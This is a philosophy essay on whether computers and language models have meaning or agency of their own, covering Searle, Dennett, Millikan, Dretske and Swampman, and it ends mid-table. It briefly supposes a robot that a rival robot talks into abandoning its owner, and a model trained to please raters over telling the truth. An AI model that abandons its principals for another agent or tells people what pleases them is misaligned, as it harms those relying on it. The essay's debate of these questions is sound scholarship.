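Searle later came to think that he had conceded too much in 1980 by assuming that a computer has syntax and lacks only meaning. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he argues that syntax isn't a physical feature of the machine either. The 0s and 1s in a home computer are voltages that engineers have decided to treat as 0s and 1s. Being a computer is therefore observer-relative, meaning that something is a computer only because people treat or use it as one.

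Searle contrasts computers with carburettors, which can be brass or steel but have to produce a particular physical effect. People say that a computer, unlike a carburettor, could be made of pigeons, because the textbook definition requires only that someone can assign 0s and 1s to its states. Searle concludes that everything is a computer on this definition. The wall behind him would be running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecule movements in it has the same structure as the program. If the wall were big enough, it would also be running any program that his brain runs.

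Chalmers replied to claims of this kind in the 1990s. He argued that a system runs a program only if its states cause one another in the way the program requires, even for inputs it never receives. If a typist using WordStar had pressed K instead of L, a K would have appeared. The wall's molecules may match what WordStar did one afternoon, but there is no reason to think they would have matched it if the typist had pressed another key. Chalmers adds that each part of the program's state must correspond to a separate part of the physical system. WordStar stores thousands of characters separately, and the wall has no parts that change as those characters would. Chalmers grants that every object runs some very simple program, but nobody claims that those programs produce minds.

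Searle partly concedes this in advance. He says that adding causal requirements to the definition could probably rule out the wall, but that syntax would still be observer-relative. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Searle's Argument* reconstructs the argument in numbered steps, starting with the premise that if many different materials can run a program, then anything can. Chalmers's reply would block that version at its first premise. To defend his claim about syntax, Searle therefore needs an example that meets Chalmers's conditions, such as a logic gate.

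A logic gate is a small circuit that takes two inputs and produces one output. Searle mentions gates described by Ned Block that use 4 volts and 7 volts. Suppose that one of them gives 7 volts only when both its inputs are at 7 volts:

| First input | Second input | Output | If 7 volts counts as 1 | If 4 volts counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 volts | 4 volts | 4 volts | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
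| 4 volts | 7 volts | 4 volts | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 7 volts | 4 volts | 4 volts | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 7 volts | 7 volts | 7 volts | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If the higher voltage counts as 1, the gate computes AND, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the lower voltage counts as 1, the same gate computes OR, because the output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Both readings are correct for every possible input, so Chalmers's conditions exclude neither.

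The choice of reading can also affect arithmetic. An adding circuit with four wires for each number can represent 0 to 15, and it subtracts 16 from any larger total. For someone who reads 7 volts as 1 and 4 volts as 0, the circuit adds 2 and 2 and gives 4. For someone who reads the voltages the other way round, it gives 5. This is because the second person's code for 2 is the first person's code for 13. In the first person's reading, the circuit adds 13 and 13 to get 26, then subtracts 16 to get 10, which the second person reads as 5. For the second person, the circuit always gives one more than the sum, minus 16 if that result is above 15.

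However, the voltages cause one another in the same way on both readings. If a mind depends on the pattern of causes, as functionalists think, it doesn't matter which voltage anyone calls 1. The two readings can also amount to the same thing once a gate is connected to something outside the circuit. Suppose a door opens only if two people press their buttons. Saying that it opens if both press is the same as saying that it stays shut if either doesn't.

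Searle accepts that there are patterns to discover in nature. He says that we might find a pattern of events in his brain that matched a program on his computer, but that it would be a computation only if someone interpreted it as one. A functionalist could accept his use of the word "computation" and still say that the pattern matters. Searle would answer that a pattern has no causal powers beyond those of the material. But then he needs an argument that the material matters to the mind, and the gate example doesn't include one.

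### Screwdrivers and banknotes

In a 1995 book, Searle says all functions are observer-relative. A screwdriver has its mass and chemical composition whatever anyone thinks, but it is a screwdriver only because people use it as one, made it to be one or regard it as one. In *Screwdriver Philosophy* (2003), the philosopher Peter Kroes objects that Searle never gives a sufficient condition for being a screwdriver. Searle suggests that an object's physical features are enough if they let it work as one. But a coin can turn a screw, and Searle says a coin isn't a screwdriver. We could say that the coin's designers meant it to be money, but Kroes asks why their intentions should count for more than those of the person turning the screw.

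The claim that a machine's meaning comes from its programmers and users has a problem, because they can disagree about that meaning. If the people who built an adding circuit read 7 volts as 1 and its new owner reads 4 volts as 1, Searle's 1980 statement doesn't specify whose reading is correct.

Kroes also argues that if the shape and hardness of a screwdriver are enough to make it one, people's intentions play only a trivial part. Calling it a screwdriver then just means that it will drive screws under the right conditions. He thinks intentions matter more when we consider objects that don't work properly. We can call a worn screwdriver a bad one only if we have some idea of what it is supposed to do. In the same way, an output of 5 is a mistake if the owner of the adding circuit wants a sum, but not if she wants one more than the sum. Searle therefore seems right that people's purposes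 determine whether the circuit is working correctly, even though they don't change its voltages.

Searle distinguishes a screwdriver, which works because of its physical structure, from a banknote, which works only because people accept it. He puts sentences, and other things whose function is to represent something, in the same group as money. By that standard, the "4" on a screen resembles a banknote. The circuit behind it is more like a screwdriver, because it would still produce the same voltages if everyone forgot what the figure meant.

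### Do a language model's words mean anything?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make a stronger claim than Searle needs. They argue that words have a literal meaning only if whatever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions.

For the first premise, they imagine that Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes it is the animal, but everyone else can see it is a piece of sports equipment. They think most people would call her statement false, even though her listeners could easily interpret it as true. So her intention decides what "bat" means. They then extend this to words that seem unambiguous. Any string of sounds or letters could belong to many possible languages, and a speaker's intentions settle which one she is using. In Britain, for instance, "boot" can mean part of a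 car, while in Canada it means footwear.

These intentions don't have to be conscious. Sita only needs an inner concept of the animal that explains why she says "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack even this. A model begins by breaking text into tokens based on how often strings of letters occur, not on what they mean. "Bat" gets the same numerical code whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment. The model then learns to predict tokens, and engineers can train the same kind of network on brain scans or protein structures. In their view, the network gets no information that its numbers stand for words.

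The point about "bat" is true only of the first step. The model then repeatedly adjusts the numbers for each token using the tokens before it, so "bat" leads to different internal activity after a sentence about caves than after one about cricket. The work on Othello and on Claude suggests that these differences can affect a model's output. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the differences are still only statistics about tokens. But they ask for a connection between internal representations and output, and we can't rule that out by looking only at how the model encodes its input.

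They also deny that a model could at least mean "and" by "and", even if it followed the right rules of inference, because the truth table for an AND gate applies to lamps and electrical panels as well as to statements. This is a good objection to the claim that the mark # must mean "and" if a program stores "P # Q" exactly when it stores both "P" and "Q". The mark means "and" if storing a sentence means accepting it, but "or" if storing a sentence means rejecting it, since someone who rejects "P or Q" has to reject both parts. A functionalist would need to show from the program's other behaviour whether it accepts or rejects the sentences it stores.

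If model output is meaningless, its usefulness needs explaining. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers give it an ersatz meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and the output is "A bat can." The reader assumes that "bat" refers to the animal, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and obviously false. In Searle's terms, Hattiangadi and Schoubye treat the output as having as-if rather than derived intentionality.

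Sita's case doesn't quite support such a strong conclusion. It shows that a speaker's intention can override the context when the two conflict, but the context may still settle something when there is no such intention. For example, when a computer assembles a railway announcement from recorded words, perhaps nobody ever intended to say that the delayed 9.15 was approaching platform 2. But if the 9.40 arrives instead, the announcement was false, and passengers can complain about it without pretending anything. The railway company did install the system to inform people about trains, so the announcement may get its meaning from that general intention.

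Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that words can keep their reference through the community that uses them. If ants happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, they have said nothing, but a student called Luke who texts the same sentence has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result. Even if Luke's only information about Peano is one sentence that he read and believed, his word refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

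A model trained on the same sentence also gets the name from text with that history. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that the model's words refer, because the model may not belong to the community in the right way. They treat whether the model itself refers to anything as a separate question. Their argument does show that a lack of contact with Peano isn't enough to rule out reference.

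Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor. To borrow a name's reference, a speaker has to intend to use the name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that this intention may be very slight, perhaps no more than a general intention to take part in a community's language. This seems easier for a model to have than a specific intention about Peano, though neither side shows that a model has it.

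Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), think philosophers should stop assuming that theories made for humans apply unchanged to machines. They propose that a name used by an AI system can refer to the main causal source of the information the system received with that name during training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so if most of the training text containing that name is about the boxer Muhammad Ali, a model telling another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to Ali. This is a serious problem for a theory based only on training, but a defender could add that the current conversation helps determine who the name refers to.

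Cappelen and Dever don't attribute speech to every machine. They say we can understand a calculator from its circuits, but can learn little from a complex AI system's circuits about why it produced a particular answer. According to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), they have since gone further and described ChatGPT as "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". This stronger claim doesn't follow from the claim that ChatGPT's words refer.

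If a model's words refer because of how people use them, their meaning is still derived in Searle's sense, but it doesn't come mainly from the model's designers and users. The engineers who trained the model and the person reading its answer may never have heard of Peano. The name refers to him because generations of other speakers have used it for him. Luke depends on those speakers too, so this dependence doesn't distinguish the model from a person. Searle would say that Luke also has a belief about Peano, while the model has none. We also can't learn from a word's history who is making a statement with it, or whether designers act through their machines.

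*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) examines the view that language models are a cultural technology, like libraries. On this view, any meaning in their output is derivative, as it is in a photocopy of a book. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies are meaningful, because they preserve what an author wrote, but they don't think the same is true of models' output. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as English texts, a model trained on them would produce the same output as one trained on English, so they conclude that the model isn't sensitive to what the words mean. But a photocopier isn't sensitive to meaning either, so the difference is that the model produces sentences that no author wrote.

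Lederman and Mahowald think that new names are the hardest case for the library view. Suppose a model working through a long program finds a fault that nobody has noticed and gives it a nickname, which it uses in later notes. No author or community has used this nickname for the fault before. If the nickname refers to the fault, one explanation is that the model has beliefs and intentions, at least on theories that attribute these to anything whose behaviour is well explained by them. Someone who thinks that all machine meaning is derived could answer that the nickname gets its reference from the ordinary English words in which the model first described the fault. That is plausible if the description identifies the right fault. But if the description was wrong and the model still uses the nickname while tracing and repairing the actual fault, something other than those words must connect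 the nickname to it.

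## The reply that human meaning is derived too

Searle distinguishes the meaning that people give to a machine's states from the meaning that human thoughts have on their own. Daniel Dennett agrees that a machine's states get their meaning from the purposes for which people build and use it, but he holds that human thoughts get theirs in much the same way, from evolution by natural selection. If he is right, having derived meaning doesn't set a machine apart from us.

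### The 1982 exchange

In April 1982, Searle reviewed *The Mind's I*, an anthology Dennett had edited with Douglas Hofstadter, in The New York Review of Books. Dennett replied there in a letter in June. He granted that a program has no causal powers of its own, but said that a computer running one can really control an oil refinery. He called such powers "control powers". According to Dennett, Searle had admitted in conversation that even a contraption of beer cans could in principle have all the control powers of a human brain. It could then control everything a human body does, including what it says about its own feelings.

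Dennett asked what such a body would lack. Searle answered that it might lack the brain's power to produce intentionality. Dennett replied that if that power is physical, it must have physical effects that outsiders could detect, yet the power made no difference to anything the body did. He joked that Searle sometimes seemed to think of intentionality as a "marvelous fluid secreted by the brain".

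Searle saw nothing mysterious in this. A steam locomotive and an electric one can pull a train at the same speed over the same distance while working differently inside. He held that thirst is a feature of the brain, as liquidity is a feature of water, so the brain doesn't have to secrete anything. He thought Dennett's view was the absurd one, because it implied that a beer-can system with the right program would have to feel thirsty and could hold that Proust was a better writer than Balzac.

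The locomotive example shows that two things can behave alike and differ inside, which Dennett could hardly deny. A brain and a beer-can machine differ inside in many ways. The example doesn't help with the harder task of showing which of those differences matter to meaning.

Searle also complained that neither the man nor the whole system has "any way of attaching any meanings to the Chinese symbols", and that no supporter of the systems reply had explained how the system could do it. In a footnote he added that Dennett couldn't explain it because Dennett, in Searle's view, thought that nothing literally has mental states with meaning and that we only adopt a certain stance towards things.

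Dennett's intentional stance means predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, repeat his example of a chess program. It is usually easier to predict the program's next move by treating it as if it wants to protect its queen than by tracing its circuits, and people can do this without any view about what the program is really like. Searle could accept that much, but he rejects Dennett's further claim that people are no different. Dennett holds that no deeper fact settles what a person's thoughts mean beyond the interpretation that makes best sense of them, and his argument about evolution supports this claim.

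### The drinks machine in Panama

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, traces the argument to a discussion in 1985, where he proposed a simple case of error, a drinks machine that accepts a worthless metal disc as a coin. Jerry Fodor answered at once that the case was irrelevant, because Searle was right that artefacts have only derived intentionality. Fodor had defended the robot reply against Searle, so his agreement on this point surprised Dennett, who decided to pursue the example.

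The machine contains a device that American engineers built to recognise US quarters. A quarter puts the device into a state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. We might say that Q means "this is a US quarter". Some metal discs also put the device into Q, and then we say it has made a mistake. But the laws of physics explain both cases equally well. The device is a quarter detector, rather than a detector of quarters and certain discs, only because of what its designers, owners and users want from it.

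Now someone installs the machine in Panama. The Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, thickness, diameter and material as US quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The machine accepts them, and that is now its function. Although nothing inside the machine has changed, the state that used to mean "this is a US quarter" now means "this is a quarter-balboa", and an American who puts in a quarter is cheating.

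Dennett also asks what the device's state means when it accepts its first balboa. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, he says this depends on why the device is in Panama. If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it could recognise balboas, its first acceptance of one is correct, even if its counter still shows the 1,435,792 coins it accepted in America. If it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, although later ones will mean something once people notice how useful the device is.

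Fodor and Searle can accept all this as a good description of an artefact. Dennett says the same about a man called Jones, who looks out of his window and thinks he sees a horse. Suppose someone takes Jones to a planet that has schmorses, a different kind of animal that looks exactly like a horse. When he sees one, he might wrongly believe that it is a horse or rightly believe that it is a schmorse. Dennett's opponents think there is a fact about which belief he has, however hard it is to discover. Dennett thinks we can look at Jones's history and surroundings, as we did with the drinks machine, and that if they don't settle the matter, nothing does.

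### A robot that protects a sleeper

A coin detector is so simple that the comparison with Jones may seem unfair. Dennett therefore imagines that you want to see the twenty-fifth century and can only do so by lying unconscious in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for over four hundred years. A fixed station could provide both, but someone might decide to build a motorway through the site, so you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move out of the way.

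You can't steer the robot while you are asleep, so it has to make its own plans. It must find energy and recognise danger. If other people have had the same idea, it will compete with their robots for fuel, or calculate whether an alliance would be better. It will set itself subsidiary goals, and some could take a century to achieve or be bad for you. Another robot might persuade it to abandon your interests for a different mission. To do all this, it would probably need to monitor its own internal states, and it could tell others what it took those states to mean.

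According to those who think artefacts have only derived meaning, the robot doesn't really plan or decide anything. It does so only in the sense that you built it to keep you alive. But Dennett points out that the biologist Richard Dawkins describes people in a similar way, as survival machines for genes that can't act quickly enough to protect themselves. This suggests an argument:

1. If something designs a machine to serve a purpose, the machine's states have only derived meaning, however sophisticated it is.
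2. Natural selection designed us to preserve our genes, much as you designed the robot to preserve you.
3. Therefore our states have only derived meaning.

Dennett accepts that human meaning is derived too, and says that a shopping list in someone's head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper. In the preprint *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality for both silicon and brain tissue. Choi identifies all intentionality with a finite mechanism that produces correct outputs over a whole domain.

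### Whether selection has anything to pass on

The obvious objection is to the second premise. French speakers could give "j'ai grand soif" its meaning because they had thoughts of their own. Natural selection has no thoughts, and calling genes selfish is only a metaphor for the fact that some leave more copies than others. If selection has no intentions, it can't pass any on to us, so our meaning can't be derived from it. Dennett acknowledges this difficulty and asks how the literal could depend on the metaphorical.

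He replies that natural selection does some of what a designer does, but without a mind. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but animals have them because of the pumping. We can therefore say what a heart is for, though nobody ever had that purpose in mind. Another of his examples comes from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, who asked why so many animals, from fish to humans, are very sensitive to patterns that are symmetrical about a vertical axis. Before there were churches and suspension bridges, hardly anything had this symmetry except another animal facing the viewer, so the sensitivity is probably there to warn an animal that something is looking at it.

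In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, Dennett discusses an 1868 complaint that, on Darwin's theory, a maker of perfect machines doesn't have to know how to make them. He thinks the claim is true and important, and compares it with Turing's discovery that a computing machine doesn't have to know what arithmetic is.

These examples are good evidence that a thing can have a function without a designer, but they don't show that our thoughts have derived meaning in Searle's sense. The meaning of a French sentence is derived in the sense that someone conferred it, while the meaning of a human thought is derived only in the sense that a long history explains how it arose. Someone could accept everything Dennett says about evolution and still call human meaning original, because natural selection is not an agent that can confer meaning.

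But this answer also supports the case that a robot could have original meaning. If a mindless process can produce creatures with original meaning, it is hard to see why an engineer couldn't. It would be strange if one of two identical robots couldn't think about fuel just because its maker knew what she was doing. Dennett's opponents must either explain why a human designer makes meaning derived but natural selection doesn't, or find some other difference between the robot and us. Searle proposes one, that the robot lacks the brain's causal powers, but this is separate from the claim that someone built it.

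### Where the borrowing stops

Derived meaning also needs a source. If every meaning came from an earlier one, nothing would mean anything, just as nobody in a town could pay for anything if everyone had to borrow their money from a neighbour. So at least one thing must have original meaning, and human minds are the obvious candidates.

Dennett agrees that the borrowing of meaning has to stop somewhere, but he says it stops with natural selection, "a blind and unrepresenting source" of our ability to represent things. He thinks this is the right place to stop because a mind at the beginning would need explaining as much as our own minds do.

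This avoids the regress. But if selection doesn't represent anything, then at some point states that were about something arose from a process that wasn't. The first creature to have such states did not get their meaning from any earlier meaning. That seems to be all a defender of original intentionality needs, although the first creature to have it may have been a worm rather than a human.

### Knowing what we mean

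People also seem to know what they mean in a way that a drinks machine doesn't. Dennett finds this view in Saul Kripke's discussion of addition. All the sums a person has ever done are consistent with addition, but also with some other rule that gives different answers for numbers she hasn't tried yet. Kripke finds it bizarre to suggest that she has no direct access to which rule she means by "plus". Searle came to connect original intentionality with consciousness, so this is a natural place for him to look for the difference between us and machines.

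Dennett thinks this confidence is an illusion. Jones's experience of the schmorse would be the same whether he was thinking of horses or of schmorses, so examining it wouldn't tell him which. Dennett also imagines a tribe that says "glug" for an explosive gas they sometimes find in their marshes, which has always been methane. When a visitor shows them acetylene, a related gas, they call that glug too. They know no chemistry, so nothing they have said or thought settles whether "glug" means methane or any gas of that general kind. Dennett concludes that there is no hidden fact about whether they have made a mistake.

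He is probably right about "glug", but an unclear boundary doesn't make a word unclear everywhere. The tribe certainly don't mean "horse" by it. The tribe also differ from the coin detector. A new owner can change what the detector's state means by moving it to another country, or stop it from being a detector at all by using it as a doorstop. An outsider can't change what "glug" means just by finding a new use for the tribe, because its meaning depends on how they use the word and what they do about the gas. This difference doesn't require consciousness, though, and the survival robot might be like us in this respect, because its states guide its own search for fuel while its owner sleeps.

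### How a history could create meaning

Millikan and Fred Dretske take positions between Dennett's and Searle's. They agree with Dennett that we can explain meaning by the history of a creature or its ancestors, but they think such a history can create original meaning without an interpreter.

Millikan's explanation starts with functions. Roughly, a heart's function is whatever earlier hearts did that helped their owners survive and reproduce, and so helps explain why there are hearts now. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, which is why we can say something is wrong with it. Similarly, if a state of an animal has the function of occurring when something is the case, it can go wrong by occurring when that isn't the case. A purely causal theory had trouble explaining how a robot could mistake a hen for a kiwi. Adding a history helps, because only some of the causes of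 a state explain why animals have it.

Searle would object that functions are observer-relative, so a theory of meaning based on them presupposes observers with minds. This objection works against the function of a banknote, but it is much weaker against Millikan's definition of function, which refers only to what earlier hearts did and how many hearts resulted. Searle could insist that such facts don't show what a heart is *supposed* to do, but Millikan needs only a difference between working and failing that doesn't depend on our opinion.

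The frog is the usual test case. Frogs catch flies by shooting out their tongues at small, dark, moving things. In a paper of 1959, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described nerve fibres from the frog's eye that respond to things of this sort. If someone tosses a lead pellet past a frog, the frog catches and swallows it. Whether its eye misinformed it depends on what the signal means:

| Possible meaning of the signal | Is the signal false when a pellet goes by? | Reason for choosing this meaning |
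|---|---|---|
| A small dark thing is moving | No | This is what the nerve fibres respond to |
| There is a fly | Yes | Flies are the usual cause in a pond |
| There is food | Yes | Catching things kept frogs alive only when the things were food |
| There is a fly or a pellet | No | This covers both causes |

Millikan asks what had to be true for the signal to be useful to the rest of the frog. The signal makes the tongue shoot out. In the past, this helped frogs survive when they caught food and wasted effort when they caught something else. The presence of food therefore explains why frogs still have the signal, so the best reading is "there is food", and a signal triggered by the pellet is an error. A signal triggered by a beetle would be correct on this reading, but would be an error if the signal meant "there is a fly".

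Other philosophers who accept the historical approach prefer the first reading. Karen Neander, for instance, argued that we should look at what the visual system itself can pick out. On that view, the eye represented the pellet correctly, and any mistake came later. Fodor thought the disagreement showed that selection couldn't determine meaning at all. Nearly every small dark thing that frogs ate was also food, so snapping at one was the same as snapping at the other, and selection couldn't favour either description. Millikan can reply that the two descriptions don't explain survival equally well, since what frogs eat keeps them alive by being nutritious, not by being dark. Dennett accepts that there is no single right answer.

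This makes the frog a poor example of perfectly definite meaning. The frog still differs from the drinks machine, because none of the readings in the table depends on what anyone wants frogs for.

Dretske relies on learning instead. Suppose a young bird eats a bitter orange butterfly, gets sick, and avoids orange butterflies from then on. A brain state that responds to the orange pattern now makes the bird keep away, because the bird has experienced the pattern together with bitterness. If the bird later avoids a harmless butterfly with the same pattern, it has made a mistake. Nobody assigned the brain state this job, whereas an engineer assigns the metal strip in a thermostat its job.

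Dretske applied this to the survival robot. Dennett reports that Dretske thought people could create an artefact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it from the moment of creation. Anything the engineers foresaw and built in would have only an assigned function, while anything the robot learned for itself in its first years of service could have a function of its own. This is a large concession, because in 1985 Dretske had sided with Searle about the computers of the day.

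Fodor objected that Dretske has to say when learning ends. During learning, each new case helps to fix what the state means, so it can't be a mistake, and nothing marks the point at which errors become possible. Dennett objected that learning isn't special. A newly hatched cuckoo looks for other eggs in the nest and tries to roll them out, without having learned to. If trial and error can give a state its function within one life, it should be able to do so over many generations too. Dretske replied that innate states like the cuckoo's aren't beliefs at all. Fodor's objection seems less serious, because people often can't say exactly when a pupil finished learning a word, but they can still recognise a clear misuse years later.

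### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson described the most awkward case for any such theory. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. Nobody can tell the copy from Davidson as it walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise his friends, returns their greetings in English, and goes to his house to work on his articles.

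Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If meaning requires a history of selection or learning, he isn't thinking about anything, and strictly speaking his heart isn't for pumping blood. Davidson accepted that Swampman couldn't mean what he did by the word "house", because he hadn't learned it in a way that would give it that meaning. Many people find this incredible, because Swampman would ask for coffee and drink it when it came, and his brain would be doing everything that Davidson's had done.

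Millikan replies that her theory is about actual creatures, and that our reactions to an impossible coincidence are a bad guide to them. If lightning assembled a car by chance, its dashboard would have a needle that looked like a fuel gauge, but it would be odd to say that the needle was giving a false reading. This is a reasonable defence of the claim about functions, but it is less convincing about thoughts, because a thought about coffee seems to depend on what is happening in someone's head now. Dretske's version is a little more convincing, since Swampman could start to learn as soon as he left the swamp and might have some meaningful states within days.

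Anyone who feels sure that Swampman thinks from the first moment has to give up the claim that a history is necessary for meaning, but could still hold that it is sufficient. It would then be easier for a machine's states to have meaning, since there would be more than one way for them to get it. A functionalist would say that the right organisation is enough, and Searle would say that Swampman thinks because he has a brain.

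### Training as a history

Language models don't have ancestors as frogs do, but training keeps some of their internal states and changes others according to how well they work. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that this can give a model's states meaning that doesn't depend on interpreters, though they don't claim that models understand anything. Their title adapts Harnad's symbol grounding problem to language models, which calculate with vectors, or lists of numbers.

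Coelho Mollo and Millière think meaning in this sense requires two things. A state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have acquired, through selection or learning, a function that involves that thing. A model meets the first condition indirectly, because people who had dealings with the world wrote the text it learned from. Most people can think about enriched uranium only because of what others have told them, much as Luke can refer to Peano. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's states likewise came to be about uranium through other people, so this dependence doesn't show that the states lack that meaning.

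The comparison is imperfect because someone who has only read about uranium has handled other metals, while a model trained only on text has never handled anything. But according to Coelho Mollo and Millière, adding a camera wouldn't be enough. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The data would be far richer than text, but would still be only records of other people's contact with the world.

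The second condition is harder to meet. In the first stage of training, a model succeeds or fails only by whether it predicts the next token, whether or not the text is true. The function this training gives the model therefore seems to concern text, not uranium.

Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look to a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model gives several answers to each prompt, and workers rank them by standards such as honesty and harmlessness. The developers use these rankings to train a second model to predict how people would rank any answer, then adjust the first model so that its answers get high scores. Since honesty is one of the standards, the model's success depends partly on how the world is. Its answers therefore acquire the function of being true, and a false answer is an error by the model's own standard. The answers can have this function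 even if errors are common. Prey animals, for example, often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm harms them much less than a missed predator.

Later training might thus give a model's states a new function, as evolution did with the wrist bone that became the panda's thumb, another of Dennett's examples. A state that first helped to predict text about uranium could later serve to get facts about uranium right.

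However, workers reward what they believe to be true. Suppose most of them think that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and rank an answer that says so above one that correctly denies it. If the model's function is to tell the truth, training has rewarded an error. If its function is to say what the workers will approve of, it has performed that function perfectly. This is the frog's problem again, with approval in place of small dark things. Millikan asked what explains the success. An answer's truth largely explains why workers approve of it when they can easily check it, but when they can't, a better explanation is that it sounds right. So the same training might give a model the function of being correct about capital cities and of being plausible about medieval tax law. The difficulty would be smaller if the reward depended on something like whether a program the model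 wrote ran, because that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

Someone could also object that the developers chose the standard of honesty, so any function it creates is one that they assigned, as the franchise holder assigned one to the coin detector. But people bred collies to herd sheep by choosing which dogs to keep, and we don't conclude that a collie sees sheep only in a sense borrowed from the breeder. Dretske's test is whether a state controls behaviour because of what it indicated during learning, and deliberate selection doesn't prevent that. The objection is stronger against Coelho Mollo and Millière's more tentative suggestion that a prompt can briefly create such a function. If a user gives a model the numerical codes for some colour names and asks for the code of another, the user sets the standard, and it disappears with the conversation.

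The argument is still in dispute. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the relevant kind of grounding connects a representation directly to things in the world, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière, looking back on their paper in a post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that language models have since become more multimodal, that people more often build them into systems that use tools, and that later training has become much more central to what they can do. These changes strengthen the 2023 case, since a model that uses tools can succeed or fail by what happens when it uses them.

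The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod starts from Millikan's account of language instead of from training. She holds that words and sentences have functions too, because speakers keep using those that have been useful. A sentence has truth conditions if it performs its function by corresponding to something in the world, much as a honeybee's dance helps other bees when its angle corresponds to the direction of the flowers. As Freire and colleagues summarise him, Grindrod argues that language models produce words by exploiting a correspondence between their internal states and the world, and that their words therefore have linguistic intentionality.

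Freire and colleagues object that, even if this is right, the model may not use the correspondence intentionally, so this gives us no reason to attribute mental properties to it. That is a good objection to inferring a mind from meaningful words, but not to the claim that the words are meaningful. A bee's dance indicates where the flowers are whether or not the bee intends anything by it.

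## Why a machine is said to act only as a tool

Even if a machine's words mean something, the machine might still be only a tool through which people act. Searle's 1980 remark that "our tools are extensions of our purposes" comes close to this view, but he was only explaining why people talk as if an automatic door knew when to open. He didn't say who opens the door when a stray cat sets off the sensor while the shopkeeper is asleep.

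Searle was more explicit by 2014, when he reviewed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in an essay called *What Your Computer Can't Know*. Bostrom's book warns that machines much cleverer than people might destroy us while pursuing some goal. Searle answered that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard's *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, 2014). He could easily imagine people programming robots to kill, but he dismissed the fear of computers "intentionally setting out on their own to destroy us" (quoted in The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, 2014). Peter Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, takes him to mean that computers have no will, and so endanger us only if people misuse them, as they can misuse fire or nuclear reactions.

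A fire can burn down a town against everyone's wishes, so the comparison with fire is not very reassuring. In the online discussion *Searle vs Bostrom*, one participant objects that Searle hasn't shown that computers lack "motivation" in the sense Bostrom needs. Bostrom needs only machines whose behaviour reliably leads to some result despite obstacles. A chess program, for example, may want nothing and still capture its opponent's queen. So if Searle is right that machines lack agency, this affects whom we should blame for what they do much more than how dangerous they are.

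### The argument in steps

Searle never sets out the reasoning from borrowed purposes to borrowed action, but it might go like this:

1. To act on its own, a thing must have purposes of its own.
2. A machine has no purposes except those that its makers and users give it.
3. A purpose that someone gives to a thing is not the thing's own.
4. Therefore a machine does not act on its own.
5. If a thing doesn't act on its own, then whatever it does, the people whose purposes it serves do through it.
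6. Therefore whatever a machine does, its makers or users do through it.

A purpose is about the result that someone wants, so Searle can use the Chinese Room to support premise 2. But the argument has the same gap here as it did for derived meaning, because something besides the program might give a machine purposes.

Premise 5 is easy to overlook, because it seems natural to think that if the machine isn't acting, someone else must be. But when the cat sets off the door, premise 5 implies that the shopkeeper let the cat in while she was asleep. It seems more accurate to say that the door opened and nobody opened it. A defender of the argument could instead make the weaker claim that what a machine does is either somebody's action or nobody's. This is much more plausible, but it no longer implies that everything a machine does is an action of its designers or users.

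### From the catapult to the language model

A catapult is a good illustration of acting through a machine. When its stone breaks a gate, we say that the besiegers broke it. If the stone flies over the wall and kills a goatherd, we say that they killed him, even though they were aiming at the gate. Searle mentions catapults in his 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science*, but only in a list of devices that people have used as models of the brain, such as the mill and the telephone switchboard. He says he has heard that some ancient Greeks thought the brain worked like a catapult.

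More recent machines leave less of the work to the people using them:

| Machine | Who picks the target? | Who sets the standard of success? | Who chooses the means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catapult | The crew | The crew | The crew, within what the builders made possible |
| Adding machine | The user, by entering a sum | The designers, who built it to follow arithmetic | The designers, who fixed the procedure |
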